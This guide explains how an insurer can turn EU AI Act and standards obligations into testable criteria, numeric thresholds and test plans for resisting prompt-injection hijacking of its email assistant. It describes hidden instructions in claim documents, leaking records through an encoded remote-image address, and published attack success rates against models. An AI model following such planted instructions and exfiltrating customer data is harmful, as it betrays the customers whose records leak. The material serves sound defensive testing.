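The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the wording from before the omnibus, so anyone who must comply should compare it with the consolidated Act. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three throughout the system's life. The provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve backups and fail-safe plans. It must also withstand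 attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data or model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

Article 15 does not name hijacking, but its passage on third parties seems broad enough to cover it. It also contains no numbers or test method, which is a harder problem for testers. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no checks from those that require judgement, and places the adequacy of cybersecurity protections among the latter. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, legal scholars Nolte et al. identified shortcomings in these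 provisions in 2024 and hoped that standards and benchmarks would fix them. Until that happens, the provider must set its own thresholds as part of the risk management that Article 9 requires. Getting this wrong can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS.

Other laws already bind an insurer that operates in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation requires it to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required most insurers to manage and test their IT systems and to oversee their IT suppliers. These two laws probably matter more for this assistant in 2026 than the AI Act does.

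### Standards and US guidance

A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the AI Act's standards in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

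The relevant standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, as the "pr" indicates. It is meant to support the security paragraph of Article 15. A provider would assess the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures, test them and document the result. The testing part has separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, red teaming and acceptance criteria, so its outline is already a useful checklist. But CEN-CENELEC excludes conventional cybersecurity from the draft, so an insurer that followed only this document could miss the overprivileged database account. The draft also lets a provider substitute other measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies them in its technical documentation.

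The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. Germany's consultation closed on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft's entry at the German standards body DIN, and CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. To make up for lost time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If that happens here, the first edition may contain problems that commenters have already pointed out. After publication, the standard would still need to be cited in the Official Journal to create the legal presumption.

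ETSI, a third European standards body, has a finished standard. In January, ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The requirements are grouped under 13 principles for five stages of a system's life, from design to end of life. According to the trade publication UKAuthority, the principles in the specification that preceded it included evaluating threats, tracking and protecting assets, and keeping humans responsible for the system. The Estonian catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so compliance is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The standard is free to download, which makes it convenient to cite in a supplier contract.

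ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The standard is voluntary, and companies can be certified against it. Because certification covers how a company manages AI, a vendor's certificate gives the insurer some evidence of orderly management but almost none about whether the vendor's model can be hijacked.

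In the United States, NIST is working on two documents that build on its older security guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) applies the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first is directly relevant to the insurer's assistant. The profile is a preliminary draft, and NIST accepted comments on it until 30 January 2026.

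The second document is more concrete. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies use, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for one kind of system. The plan in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes overlays for assistants built on language models and for single agents, which are what the insurer would want. As of 20 October 2026, though, the only overlay text available was a January outline for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) expects to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST also assumes that the organisation already has its moderate set of ordinary controls, so a small broker could not treat an overlay as a complete list of controls.

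The DoD guide, whose second version dates from July 2025, covers AI systems that the department operates or that contractors operate for it. It offers guidance and best practice, but the policies it cites are binding on those systems. Each DoD organisation decides its own risk tolerance. The insurer doesn't have to follow the guide, but it could adopt the rule on departures from the standard controls, which requires the system owner to document them in the security plan, where the official who authorises the system can see them.

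Because so many of these texts are drafts, the insurer should keep a register with one line for each obligation, listing the version, whether it is binding, when someone last checked it, and the criterion that covers it. The register will then show which obligations have no criterion.

### Making a criterion testable

Project documents often contain sentences like "The assistant resists prompt injection." Everybody can agree to this, but it doesn't specify what to test or how thoroughly, so two honest testers could report opposite results. One might send fifty well-known attacks to the bare model and see it refuse them all, while the other spends a week on the complete assistant and extracts a customer file.

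A testable criterion specifies the system, the condition, the attacker, the outcome and the measure. For the insurer's gravest outcome it could read:

> The system under test is a complete copy of the live assistant, in a named version, with its filters and permissions switched on and fake customer records in its database. The attacker is an outsider who has no login but knows the assistant's standing instructions. While the assistant handles a genuine claim, the attacker hides instructions in the accompanying documents, and may revise the attack over N emails. The assistant must not pass any part of a customer's record to anyone outside the company except that customer. The test measures the share of attempts in which any part of a record leaks by any route, and this share must not exceed the threshold.

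Each part of the criterion prevents one way of making the system look safer than it is. If the system weren't specified, testers could use the bare model or a copy with stricter filters than the version customers will use. The condition is included because an assistant that receives only attacks may look safer than one processing a real claim, which gives it good reason to open the customer's file and write a reply. The attacker's description prevents testers from relying on a fixed list of attacks that everyone has seen.

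If the outcome had been worded "does not send records to the attacker", the testers would have had to decide whether a file sent to the wrong customer counted as a failure. "Outside the company except that customer" makes clear that it does. This wording also allows the assistant to forward a difficult email to a claims handler, which it is supposed to do.

For this measure, an attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario. A scenario combines a legitimate task, an attacker's goal and a place where the attack enters. "By any route" means testers must watch outgoing mail and network connections as well as the text of the reply. To make this easier, they can plant a unique string in each fake record and search for it in everything that leaves the system. This search could miss a record that an attacker gets the assistant to translate or encode, so testers should also read a sample by hand.

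The insurer could instead count the scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeded. That figure is often much higher, since a scenario in which one attempt in ten succeeds will usually have at least one success in twenty attempts. Either measure is legitimate, but the criterion must specify one before the test so that nobody can choose the more flattering one afterwards.

The criteria need a separate rule for the borderline case in which the assistant obeys the hidden instruction and tries to send the file, but the mail gateway stops it. The system still meets the criterion, because the gateway is inside the boundary and no record got out. The testers should nevertheless log the event separately, because it shows that only the gateway protected the customer's privacy.

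The threshold has no value yet, because management has to derive one from its risk tolerance.

### A criterion for each class of attack

The table gives one example criterion for each main class of attack. All the criteria apply to the same complete copy of the assistant, but their thresholds may differ.

| Class | Model criterion | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | When an outsider sees only whether an email gets an answer and may reword it up to N times, the share of malicious emails that pass the filter does not exceed the threshold. | Attack testing |
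| Poisoning | Every document used for training, and every reference text the assistant consults, has a recorded source and a named approver, and no outsider can alter it. | Inspection of provenance and write access |
| Extraction | When a customer questions the assistant over N emails, the share of attempts that reveal marked text from its training data does not exceed the threshold. | Attack testing, or inspection of training records if the insurer trained nothing on private text |
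| Direct prompt injection | When a policyholder argues with the assistant over N emails, the share of attempts that reveal another customer's policy does not exceed the threshold. | Attack testing, plus inspection of which records the assistant can open |
| Hijacking | When an outsider hides instructions in documents that accompany a genuine claim, the share of attempts in which a customer's record reaches an outsider does not exceed the threshold. | Attack testing, plus inspection of where the assistant can send data |
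| Supply-chain compromise | The assistant runs only model versions and libraries on an approved list, each with a known supplier and an integrity check where one is possible, and the vendor gives notice before changing the model. | Inspection of the list, the running system and the contract |

Inspection means reading configurations, contracts and records, and confirming them with an ordinary check. To verify access rights, an engineer lists everything the assistant's account can open and compares it with what the job requires. She can then log in with that account and try to open a personnel file. The result will be the same every time, however she words the request, so one careful check can be enough until somebody changes the settings. NIST's outline contains several controls of this kind. The one for least privilege limits users, services, models and data pipelines to the rights they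 need. Others on its candidate list cover provenance and preventing exfiltration.

Inspecting the configuration or the model's internals cannot show whether the model will follow a hidden instruction. Only attack testing provides evidence, which is statistical, and the results vary with the wording of the attack.

The insurer should therefore replace the second kind of evidence with the first wherever it can. If the mail tool accepts only the email address on file for the customer whose claim is open, a hijacked assistant cannot mail the record to a stranger, whatever instructions it receives. An engineer can verify that rule by inspection. Attack testing is still necessary for routes that the recipient rule doesn't block. An attacker might get the assistant to include a remote image in an otherwise normal reply to the customer, with the customer's details written into the image's web address.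 When the customer's mail program loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server.

Inspecting provenance shows where a document or model came from, but even a reputable supplier can unknowingly pass on a poisoned file. Attack testing is also unlikely to expose a backdoor in that file. This risk mostly remains for a purchased model, and the insurer should record it as residual risk instead of writing a criterion that nobody could check.

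### Common errors

Many teams start from a public benchmark because it comes with scenarios, scoring and other people's results. Their criterion then becomes something like "an attack success rate below 5% on benchmark X". That figure is useful for comparing models before a purchase, but it is a poor criterion because the benchmark's makers chose the tasks and attacks without knowing this insurer's assets. The insurer can still borrow scenarios from a benchmark if it writes its own criteria first and then discards the scenarios that don't fit them.

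If the criteria cover only attacks, an assistant that refuses to answer anybody will meet all of them. Even a smaller change can easily harm legitimate use. For example, a developer tightens the email filter after a bad test result and the attack success rate falls, but nobody notices that the filter now blocks honest customers who forward repair estimates. The insurer therefore also needs a criterion for legitimate use. It could set a maximum share of genuine emails that the assistant may wrongly block or fail to answer, measured with the same version and settings as in the attack tests. The sample should include awkward but innocent emails, such as one from a customer who writes "please ignore my previous message and use this address instead", since a crude filter will classify it as an attack.

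Criteria often leave out suppliers because the team covers only what it can change. Yet the model is the part that the insurer understands least. Kressel and colleagues observe that most organisations acquire their language models from others and have little or no means of determining the risks of running them. The insurer can't fix that alone, but it can write criteria that the vendor must meet with documents: which version is running, how long the vendor keeps customers' emails and who can read them, how much notice it gives before changing the model, and how quickly it reports a security incident. These criteria belong in the contract, because the insurer has little leverage after signing it. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to giving the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the 2026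 omnibus added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to a fine.

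## Turning risk tolerance into pass and fail thresholds

The insurer's hijacking criterion refers to a threshold that nobody has set yet. The testers will report a count, such as 3 leaks in 5,000 attempts, and they need that threshold to judge it. Directors usually state their risk tolerance in words, so somebody has to turn it into a maximum leak rate before the first test.

### What the board has to decide

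Many boards would begin with "We have no tolerance for the loss of customer data." They may well mean it, but it gives the testers nothing to work with. Taken literally, it would rule out the assistant and ordinary email too, because claims handlers sometimes send a file to the wrong person. A usable statement names an event, a period and a probability. In the invented case, the insurer's board agrees to this:

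> We accept at most a 5% chance in any year that a hijacked assistant sends customer records to an outsider.

That is roughly one such breach in twenty years. Insurers should be familiar with this kind of threshold, since EU rules make them hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The board might arrive at 5% by weighing the cost of a breach against what the assistant saves and considering the risk it already bears from human error. A more cautious board could choose 1%, and engineers could not prove either choice wrong.

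NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes in the AI Risk Management Framework. Two of them are that the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3). Under Measure 2.6, the residual risk should not exceed that tolerance. This outcome concerns safety, but the insurer needs the same comparison for security. NIST does not explain how to get from a tolerance to a test result.

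Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. They must test before the system goes on the market or into service, and they must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and overall. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". The term seems to mean a limit on how often a failure may happen, but the Act sets no such limits. The insurer should set its thresholds before testing even if its assistant is not high-risk, because passing a threshold chosen after seeing the result is very weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

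### Kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is an absolute limit on the attack success rate. Testers can check it easily, but the percentage chosen needs a justification, and round numbers such as 1% or 5% often have none.

For the gravest outcomes, managers may prefer to allow no observed successes at all, because they don't want to approve a threshold that tolerates a leak. This rule means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. An assistant that leaks once in every 100 attempts still has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 attempts without a leak, so a team under pressure could pass by testing less. The rule is reasonable if the insurer fixes the number in advance. It also ensures that someone investigates every leak found in testing before launch.

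The insurer could instead compare the assistant with the claims handlers who read these emails today, some of whom are fooled by fraudsters. If the testers send the same malicious emails to both, they can see which does better without estimating how many attacks arrive in a year. But the assistant can fail in a different pattern from the handlers. In the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (the report of test results published with the model), Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. The same email might not fool every handler, because some are more suspicious than others and one may ring a colleague. The handlers may also have been making more mistakes than the board realised, so matching their performance may not be good enough. The comparison works better for misstatements of a customer's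 cover than for the mass loss of records, because each misstatement usually harms one customer and the insurer may already know how often handlers make that mistake.

Severity tiers give each unacceptable outcome its own limit, so the rate the insurer would tolerate for clumsy sentences about cover doesn't also apply to stolen medical reports. Within a tier, the insurer can add a middle band between pass and fail that permits a limited release. Without one, a narrow fail forces managers to either cancel the launch or pretend the threshold was different, and many would pretend under commercial pressure. The band needs its own limits and a definition of "limited", or managers could use it for every disappointing result.

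### The insurer's number

The derivation uses three quantities, all for the gravest outcome on the insurer's list:

- p is the attack success rate: the share of attack emails that get the assistant to send a customer's record to an outsider.
- q is the chance that later safeguards miss this action.
- N is the number of attack emails that arrive in a year.

The insurer assumes that N is 1,000 and q is 0.1. Both figures are invented. A real insurer might estimate N from its email filter's logs and its fraud team's records, and q from an exercise in which staff don't know which outgoing messages are fakes.

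One attack email causes a breach if it hijacks the assistant and the later safeguards also miss the result. The chance of that is pq, so the chance that one email does no harm is 1 − pq. If the emails are independent of one another, the chance of a whole year without a breach is (1 − pq)ᴺ. The board's statement therefore becomes:

> 1 − (1 − pq)ᴺ ≤ 0.05

Rearranging gives pq ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/N). For 1,000 emails, the right-hand side is about 0.0000513. Dividing by q = 0.1 gives the insurer's threshold, a maximum p of about 0.0513%, or 1 in 1,950. The 2% rate that separated the two versions of the assistant earlier is about 39 times this threshold, and with the same N and q it would mean an 86% chance of a breach each year.

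Testers can easily count a safeguard twice here. The tests run with the assistant's filters and mail gateway switched on, so p already reflects their effect. The factor q covers only safeguards that act later in live use, such as staff who review suspicious outgoing mail before the server releases it. If the testers include that review in the test, they are measuring pq, and the limit is 1 in 19,500. If they mistakenly apply the 1 in 1,950 limit to that measurement, they could approve an assistant with a 40% chance of a breach each year.

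The table gives the highest attack success rate that keeps the yearly chance of a breach at 5%.

| | q = 0.01 | q = 0.1 | q = 1 (no later safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1,000 | 0.513% (1 in 195) | 0.0513% (1 in 1,950) | 0.00513% (1 in 19,500) |
| N = 10,000 | 0.0513% (1 in 1,950) | 0.00513% (1 in 19,500) | 0.000513% (1 in 195,000) |

At such low rates, the board's limit means that the expected number of breaches a year, N × p × q, may not exceed about 0.0513. The threshold for p is therefore inversely proportional to both the number of attacks, N, and the miss rate of later safeguards, q. An insurer that faces ten times more attacks than it assumed can keep the same threshold by reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01, which may be easier than making the model ten times harder to fool.

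The same arithmetic lets the insurer justify a middle band between pass and fail. Suppose a handler must approve each message containing a customer record before it is sent, and this reduces q to 0.01. The insurer can then tolerate an attack success rate of up to 0.513%. It can allow full release if the test result is at most 0.0513%, and release with handler approval if the result is above 0.0513% but no higher than 0.513%. Above that, it must bar the assistant from sending records. The middle band depends on handlers missing only one bad message in 100. The insurer has to check this, because a tired handler may do much worse.

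### Hijacking rates that developers have published

Whether the insurer can achieve 1 in 1,950 depends partly on which model it buys. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor to Fable 5.2. The extra safeguards in the table are probes that check incoming data for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. For web browsing, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

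| Setting | Attacks | Success per attempt | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks (Gray Swan benchmark) | Fixed set from public competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding | Adaptive, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | Adaptive, newer attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | Adaptive | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | First developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |

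The benchmark is the closest thing here to an independent test. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked across several models. It isn't wholly independent, because Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe the competition behind it, include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as well as of the British and American government institutes. An attacker given 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most models. But the 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 on a single try is still about twice the insurer's limit.

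An email assistant most resembles the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, where the attack success rate after 15 tries rounded to 0.0%. That is encouraging for the insurer, but the attacks came from a fixed list that wasn't written to target this assistant. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked, and gave it 200 tries at each. Anthropic calls this a "deliberately permissive" assumption, because real attackers usually don't know the target so well and risk being detected with each try. The insurer's imagined attacker has read the assistant's instructions and can revise the attack after each reply, so its real success rate probably lies in the very wide range between the results of these two kinds of test.

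The coding figures also partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's service passes it requests that look like hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An insurer that bought Fable 5.1 for its own resistance to attack might therefore be relying on a different model for some emails without knowing it, and should ask the vendor when such switches happen.

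The choice of attacker can reverse which of two models looks safer. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 (with its reasoning mode on) and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The newer one succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A threshold therefore has to specify the attack tool and its version, because an unchanged model can go from pass to fail when testers upgrade the tool.

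Figures from other developers are even harder to compare. OpenAI reported in October that its model GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the remaining 2.87% is treated as an attack success rate, the insurer's formula gives a 94% chance of a breach each year. But OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's do not measure the same thing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for an earlier generation of models and found that the four companies published different kinds of documents and used different tests.

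These figures can't replace a test of the insurer's own assistant. But they suggest that the model alone probably won't reach 1 in 1,950 against a determined attacker, and that much of the protection will have to come from permissions and later checks.

### Whether the number is falsely precise

A sceptical engineer could accept the algebra and still reject the result, because nobody knows how many attack emails (N) will arrive next year. If N could be anything from 100 to 100,000, the threshold could be anything from about 0.5% to 0.0005%, and reporting it as "0.0513%" presents a guess as a measurement. N also depends on p, since fraudsters who hear that an assistant gives out records will send it more email, but the formula treats the two as independent.

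Independence is doubtful too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The gap was larger for its successor, Opus 4.6, when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have passed 98% by the twentieth.

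The likely explanation is that some scenarios are easy to break and others nearly impossible, so an attacker who fails at a hard one gains little by trying again. For a given average rate, this variation makes the insurer's formula overstate the chance of having any breach in a year, which is an error on the safe side. But an attacker who finds an email that works can send it again for other customers, so the insurer might go several years without a breach and then have two hundred in a weekend. The board's statement about "a 5% chance" does not distinguish that weekend from a single leaked file.

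Multiplying p by q has a similar weakness, and here the error can understate the risk. It assumes that later safeguards catch a fixed share of hijacked actions, whatever the attack. In Anthropic's results, the share of successful attacks that survived the extra safeguards varied widely, although the ratios are rough because they compare separate runs. In coding, the probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 to about 22% of its original level for either attacker. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, about 81% remained against the newer attacker with the reasoning mode on. In the tests on graphical interfaces, two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with the probes, the same rate as without them. In the browsing tests, which included the classifier for dangerous actions, successful attacks on Fable 5.1 fell from 29 to none. The insurer's assumed 0.1 lies within this range, but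 so do values that would make its threshold ten times stricter. A clever attacker will also look for emails that fool both the assistant and the reviewer.

These objections do real damage to the decimals. They do less to the practice of setting a number, for three reasons.

The insurer can work with ranges by publishing the whole table of thresholds, explaining which assumptions it finds plausible, and choosing a cautious cell. Stating the limit as "about 1 in 2,000, assuming 1,000 attacks a year" lets readers see which assumption to question. If the fraud team later counts 4,000 attack emails in six months, the insurer will know that its threshold was too loose and by roughly how much. If the plausible range includes 1 in 195,000, showing that an assistant meets that limit would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, so it makes more sense to change the assistant than to test it.

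Design limits do not depend on an estimate of N. The rule that the mail tool sends only to the address on file works however many emails an attacker sends. If the database account can open only the record of the customer whose claim is open, each successful attack exposes at most one customer. A daily limit on how many records can leave would hold the number of customers exposed in the bad weekend to about ten. Because these limits contain the harm even if the estimates are wrong, the insurer should write them into its criteria beside the rate, and use the rate to check the routes they leave open.

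The last reason applies to the insurer as well as the small broker. An organisation without a stated threshold still applies one, but nobody has had to defend it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, makes a similar complaint about a biological-weapons threshold. He agrees with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed it, but wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He describes the process as gathering data and then going by feel, though he says the decisions are good most of the time. Experienced people can judge well without a formula, and a bad formula can overrule them. But outsiders who have to rely on the decision, such as the insurer's customers, can't tell good judgement from luck if nobody wrote down what would have changed the decision.

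### Averages that hide the worst outcome

Even a well-derived threshold can give the wrong result if testers compare it with the wrong average. Suppose they make 2,000 attempts at each of the five outcomes on the insurer's list, 10,000 in all, and record five successes. The overall rate is 0.05%, just inside the limit. But if all five successes were leaks of customer records to an outsider, the rate for that outcome is 5 in 2,000, or 0.25%, nearly five times the limit. A report that gave only the overall rate would be accurate but could mislead the board.

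Anthropic's benchmark results show the same effect on a real model. The overall 1.0% after 15 tries combines 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a graphical interface. The overall figure would mislead a customer who planned to let the model click through web forms. Anthropic published this breakdown, and buyers should ask every vendor for one.

Separating the outcomes only partly solves the problem, because the testers choose the mix of scenarios and the attacker doesn't have to follow it. In the older coding test, the extra safeguards cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 to 2.05% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak will use only those, and the average will then understate p in the formula. The insurer should set one limit for the average and another for any single scenario. It might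 require a fix and a retest for every scenario in which a record leaks more than once, even if the average is well below 0.0513%.

### Thresholds that move after the result

Suppose the insurer's test gives a rate of 0.08%, which is too high for full release. The launch date is close, and somebody says that 1,000 attacks a year always seemed pessimistic and 600 would be more realistic. With 600, the formula allows 0.0855%, so the assistant passes. Nobody has lied, and 600 may be the better estimate. But nobody would have looked for it if the result had been 0.04%, so the insurer has in effect corrected only the assumptions that prevented a pass.

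A real test result can be harder to judge against a threshold. Anthropic's compliance framework has a tier for harmful manipulation that a model reaches if, among other things, it can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic tested a version of its then-newest model that had received less training to refuse harmful requests. The model ran simulated social media campaigns in two scenarios and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with the tier. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive". It explained that the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to separate capability levels near the threshold, and that another AI model simulated the targets, which might not react as people would.

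Both reasons are sensible. Anthropic could hardly have known the first before it saw the scores, but it knew in advance that the targets were simulated and could have stated before the test that a high score would not be enough. In fairness, a low score might have shown that the model was below the tier, even if a high score cannot show that it is above, and many tests have this kind of limit. But a team that uses such a test should record the limit beforehand, together with what it will do after a high score, so that it cannot reserve the label "inconclusive" for results it dislikes.

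Thresholds sometimes have to change, for example, when the assistant gets a new permission, the fraud team finds a new kind of attack, or an early threshold turns out to rest on a mistake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, which lists updated thresholds for two risks, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Publishing such changes lets readers compare the old rule with the new one and ask about the reasons.

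A page of rules should be enough for the insurer. Before testing, the board's representative signs and dates the threshold, the values of N and q, and the evidence for them. Anyone who wants to change these later needs evidence independent of the test result, and someone who isn't responsible for the launch date must approve the change. The test report then gives the result against both the old and new thresholds. If the fraud team finds that only 600 attacks arrive each year, the insurer can use that figure, and the board will still see that the assistant failed under the assumption the board originally approved.

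## Writing the test plan

The insurer has a criterion for hijacking and a limit of about 1 in 1,950, but two competent teams could test the assistant against them and get different results. One might test last month's version, and the other might give its attackers twice as many tries. A test plan settles these choices in advance, in enough detail for another team to repeat the work. It also protects the testers, because a product manager who dislikes the result can't easily object to the attacks if he signed the plan that lists them.

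### What goes into the plan

| Item | What the insurer has to choose |
|---|---|
| Objective and criterion | The decision the test will inform, and the exact criterion |
| Version and configuration | The model version, standing instructions, filters, permissions and settings |
| Method | Inspection, automated benchmark, expert attack team, field trial or a mixture |
| Scenarios | The legitimate tasks, attacker's goals and entry points to combine |
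| Attacker's budget | The number of tries, the time, the software and what the attacker knows |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a success, who decides, and what happens to failed runs |
| Sample size | The number of scenarios, and of attempts in each |
| Threshold | The signed limit, and the figure that testers will compare with it |
| Start and stop conditions | What must be ready first, and what interrupts or ends the test |
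| Roles and independence | Who attacks, who scores, who can halt the test and who receives the result |
| Records | What the testers keep, for how long, and who can read it |

The model version is hard to pin down when a vendor hosts the model, because a product name may point to whatever the vendor released last. The insurer should ask for a dated version that the vendor promises not to change, and log the version that the service reports with each answer. It can also send the same few harmless emails every morning and look for a sudden change in the replies. If the vendor replaces the model partway through testing, the testers have to start again, because their earlier attempts tested a different assistant.

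The insurer could let its testers pick whichever scenarios seem promising, or it could build a grid. Five legitimate tasks, four entry points and three attacker goals give 60 scenarios. The tasks might be a new claim, a question about cover, a late payment, a renewal and a request for a copy of the policy. The attack can enter through the text of an email, an attachment, an older message quoted below a new one, or a note in the claims database. The attacker may want the assistant to mail one customer's record to an outside address, hide the details in the web address of an image, or send out many customers' records at once. A grid makes it harder to skip the dull combinations, but it gives every combination equal weight, although real attackers will favour some. The report should therefore also give the result for each scenario.

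The scoring rule has to cover runs that go wrong. If the assistant crashes in 300 of 6,000 attempts, the testers should repeat those attempts rather than count them as safe. They should also report the number of crashes, because a document that reliably crashes the assistant is itself a finding.

Most start conditions are simple checks that the frozen copy is running, the fake records are in the database, the logs work, and management has signed the thresholds. The testers should also have fed the scorer some leaks they made themselves and shown that it can recognise them. Tests of capable agents need an isolated environment, so that nothing an agent does can reach real systems or people.

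Anyone on the team should be able to halt the test if real customer data turns up in it or a message escapes to a real address. The results are a poor reason to stop. A team that may finish early when results look good will sometimes pass a bad assistant by luck. Stopping at the first leak avoids that error, but the insurer then learns of only one weak scenario when there may be six. It is better to finish the run and start a new count after any fix, because attempts against the old version are not reliable evidence about the repaired one.

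The people who built the assistant know best where it is fragile, but they also have the strongest reasons to want those weaknesses to go unnoticed. They can brief the attackers but shouldn't score the attempts. The attackers shouldn't score them either, especially if the insurer pays them for each finding. A small firm may not have enough people to separate these roles, but it could at least have someone from outside the project check every disputed case.

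The records should allow an outsider to recalculate the result. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a proposed framework for checking AI agents continuously, sets a sensible minimum by giving each record a time and a plain success or failure. The insurer should add the version, the scenario, the full text of the attack, every tool the assistant used and everything that left the system. The framework then combines the success rates of individual tests into a weighted average for each risk or objective, and also compares that average with a threshold. This step is riskier because an average can hide the worst outcome, so the insurer should keep its separate limits.

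### Four methods and what they cost

Inspection is the method that takes the least work for settings and permissions. For example, checking what the assistant's database account can open might take an engineer an afternoon. Inspection can't show how a model will respond to a cleverly worded document.

Automated benchmarks can answer some questions of that sort. They take computing time and a few days of an engineer's work, and a second team can repeat them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. A public benchmark can help the insurer choose a model, but the insurer needs its own automated scenarios to test the assistant.

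An expert attack team costs much more, since a few skilled people may spend weeks on one system. They can notice things that nobody thought to put in a grid, such as the assistant treating a claims note as more reliable than an email. But a team that finds four ways to steal a record in two weeks hasn't measured what share of attacks would succeed, because it looked wherever the system seemed weak. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore recommends pairing such teams with testing, and extending their work beyond single automated questions to longer, realistic exchanges, since some behaviour appears only after sustained use. The insurer can do the pairing cheaply by turning each attack the experts find into an automated scenario and running it many times.

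Field trials test the assistant with real customers. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, distinguishes tests that run entirely on a computer from evaluations of what happens when people use a system in everyday contexts. Its first step is to ask the people affected what worries them and turn their answers into a "context brief". The insurer's claims handlers would probably mention things the security team hadn't considered, such as customers who send photographs of handwritten letters. A trial also shows whether handlers read the drafts before approving them.

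A field trial is a weak test of security, though. At the assumed 1,000 attack emails a year, about 83 arrive in a month. An assistant that leaked records ten times as often as the insurer's limit allows would still have about a 65% chance of handling all 83 without a leak. A month without a leak is therefore almost no evidence that the assistant meets the limit, and any leak would expose real customers' records. The insurer should run its field trial last, with a handler approving each reply, and use it mainly to learn about honest customers and its own staff.

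### What the published guidance adds

The insurer can start from an existing template. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international series on software testing, includes templates for test documents, among them a plan with conditions for suspending and resuming a test. The series was written for ordinary software, so its templates offer little help with attackers who adapt or answers that vary from run to run. ISO/IEC 42119 is a newer series on testing AI, and its second part, from 2025, relates the older series to AI systems. The parts of ISO/IEC 42119 are appearing separately, so a contract that cites it should name the part and the year.

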